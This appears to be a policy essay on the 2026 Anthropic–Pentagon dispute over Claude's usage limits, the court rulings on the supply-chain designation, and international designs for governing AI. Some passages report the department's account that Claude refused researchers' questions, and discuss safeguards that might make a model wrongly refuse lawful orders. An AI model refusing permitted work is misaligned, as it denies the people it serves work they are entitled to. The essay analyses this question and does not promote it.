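Anthropic tried to enforce part of the rule by contract. Its terms with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered that its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

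Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump announced that every federal agency would stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to ban Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

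Amodei explained the refusal in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He believes that defending democracies with AI is of "existential importance", and says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He wanted only two exceptions, one for surveillance and one for autonomous weapons. He argues that surveillance law, which still allows bulk purchases of personal data, hasn't caught up with AI. He also says the department didn't accept his offer to help make autonomous weapons more reliable.

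The Pentagon describes Anthropic's terms as much more restrictive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that they also ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management applications". He argued that because weapons makers are the department's supply chain, a tool they can't use is a risk to that supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

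The department gave the court two examples, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At one government agency, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle. Amodei says that Anthropic never objected to a particular military operation. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the potential operation was only hypothetical.

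In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei writes that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that his exceptions concern broad kinds of use. The distinction is sensible, but a ban on a kind of use still rules out particular operations. The department can fairly ask why an unelected company should decide which lawful operations the military can carry out.

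Anthropic challenged the department in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and permanently blocked it. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

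The rulings differ partly because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington judges also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before such a ban, but decided that this did not change the result. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivering it. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

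Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the ban on Claude in the department's supply chain stands.

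OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon make the department's position harder to understand. OpenAI says they rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which sound much like the limits Hegseth refused to accept from Anthropic. The terms may differ in ways that matter to the military. If they don't, the dispute was less about those uses than about Anthropic's public refusal to give way.

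The dispute also exposes a problem with the safeguards against coups. Davidson and his co-authors want AI that refuses to help with illegal seizures of power, but such a model may also wrongly refuse a lawful order, which the department treats as a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Companies could respond by removing safeguards. Banning a supplier also leaves the government more dependent on the others.

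Congress could decide which uses of AI to forbid, and courts could enforce its decision against the government and every supplier. Neither a company's contract nor a defence secretary's order is a good way to settle the question. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and Amodei wants laws against AI-powered abuses at home. Congress has not yet acted, and the government that his strategy would strengthen has not agreed to even two of the limits he thinks it needs.

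### If the leading democracy weakens

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden measures democracy using ratings by thousands of experts. In its 2026 report, it downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, which has meaningful elections but weaker checks on its government. Freedom House's score for the United States has fallen from 94 out of 100 in 2010 to the low eighties. Freedom House still rates the country as free, and gives China a score of 9.

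These scores rest on expert judgement, and some of the experts may be reacting to a president they dislike. American voters also gave the opposition control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, which voters in an autocracy couldn't have done. The indices still show a democracy rather than a dictatorship, though one with weaker protections than before. But they make it unwise for a strategy to assume that the United States will always be a liberal democracy.

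The problem grows with the length of the lead. If American democracy had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 40 percent chance of failing within 50 years. Whoever overthrew the constitution would then inherit any lasting advantage in AI, which might help them stay in power. In this respect, the temporary lead that Amodei asks for in 2024 is safer than the "eternal 1991" he hopes it will produce.

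Other members of the coalition could do little if the United States became autocratic. They could expel a small country that did so and stop supplying it with AI, but the United States would keep most of the chips and models, and the other members would lose access. The entry requirements in Amodei's June 2026 essay would therefore be least effective against the member that could do the most harm.

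### Someone will lead

Defenders of the strategy reply that someone will lead in AI whatever the democracies do, and that a constitutional state is easier to check than a one-party state. The Pentagon dispute supports the second claim. Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the military, sued the government, won one of its two cases and still went public. When the Chinese billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities halted the record share sale of his company, Ant Group, within days, and he largely disappeared from public view for months.

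American checks on power are slow, however. Almost six months passed between Hegseth's determination and Judge Lin's ruling. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. The appeals court also deferred to the government because national security was involved. If powerful AI advances as quickly as Amodei expects, a leader could do a lot of harm before a judge ruled.

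Someone will probably lead, since two countries are unlikely to be exactly level, but a small lead concentrates much less power than a decisive one. China could be a few months behind the United States and still defend itself, and two American companies that are nearly level can limit each other. The reply that someone will lead therefore doesn't show that one government or company has to end up with most of the power.

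### Sharing control

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a more international design in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States founded it with a group of mostly Western countries in 1964, when American satellite technology was well ahead of everyone else's. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a better model for AI than the usual examples, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because it built a technology that was both commercially and strategically important.

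Intelsat's voting rules gave the United States a reason to join without giving it complete control. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the American company Comsat started with 61 percent. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block any of them but needed partners to pass one. A permanent agreement with more than 80 members took effect in 1973 and limited any one country to 40 percent of the votes.

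An AI version could start the same way, with temporary rules that favoured the United States and a date for negotiating fairer ones. This would give the allies a real say and fit Ikenberry's advice to share power while the leader still has plenty of it. It would also make an American coup less useful, provided some of the computers that could run the models, and some of the people who knew how, were abroad.

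The comparison with Intelsat is limited because the United States gave up much less by sharing satellites that carried telephone calls than it would by sharing AI that could plan a war or design its own successor. America also had one main satellite company in 1964, whereas it now has several AI companies whose shareholders expect to profit from their work. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system, Intersputnik, though China joined Intelsat in 1977. A shared AI project might likewise attract some autocracies without ending the rivalry with the strongest one.

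A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis goes further. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Intelsat never had such a complete monopoly over what its members could build. The plan would end the race if all countries obeyed, but it would also create a single place from which someone could try to take control.

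A less ambitious option is to keep several companies in several countries, give outside inspectors access to all of them, and forbid any government from relying on one supplier for its army. This fits Davidson's safeguards best, but it leaves in place the competitive pressure that worries Tegmark. None of these designs removes both dangers. An Intelsat-style project with independent inspectors seems a reasonable compromise, since it reduces rivalry among the allies without giving one country or company full control.

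### An American case or an impartial one

Some left-wing critics argue that Amodei confuses an autocratic government with an aggressive one. They say that China's treatment of its own citizens doesn't show that it threatens anyone else, and that treating it as an enemy makes a world war fought with AI more likely. They see AI and nationalism as a deadly combination and would strengthen international institutions instead.

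The criticism works well against an argument for the strategy based only on American safety, because repression inside China would then be a poor reason to contain it. But Amodei also cares about the Chinese people, who he says are the most likely to suffer from the party's use of AI. From an impartial point of view, their freedom counts as much as anyone else's, and so do the lives of people who might die in a war that the coalition's ambitions helped to cause.

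*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), a RAND paper, applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons to this problem. An agent-relative reason depends on who you are, like an American president's special duty to protect Americans, while an agent-neutral reason, like the badness of suffering, applies to everyone. Cibralic thinks leaders have both kinds of duty and can't simply weigh one against the other. On this view, they should first rule out strategies that risk catastrophic and irreversible harm to anyone, and favour their own citizens only among the strategies that remain.

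Some of Amodei's case passes this test. Everyone has a reason to prevent a worldwide dictatorship, and most people outside China would probably be safer if democracies didn't fall behind China in AI. Export controls that prevented a Chinese monopoly could therefore be justified to someone in Kenya or Brazil, especially if those countries shared in the benefits.

An American monopoly is much harder to justify to the about 96 percent of the world's people who aren't American and can't vote for the government that would hold it. Someone who didn't know which country they would be born in might well prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but would have good reason to prefer shared control to either. Permanent domination by an unaccountable power is also an irreversible harm, wherever that power is based. Cibralic's rule would therefore allow a democratic lead only with limits strong enough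 to survive a bad American government.
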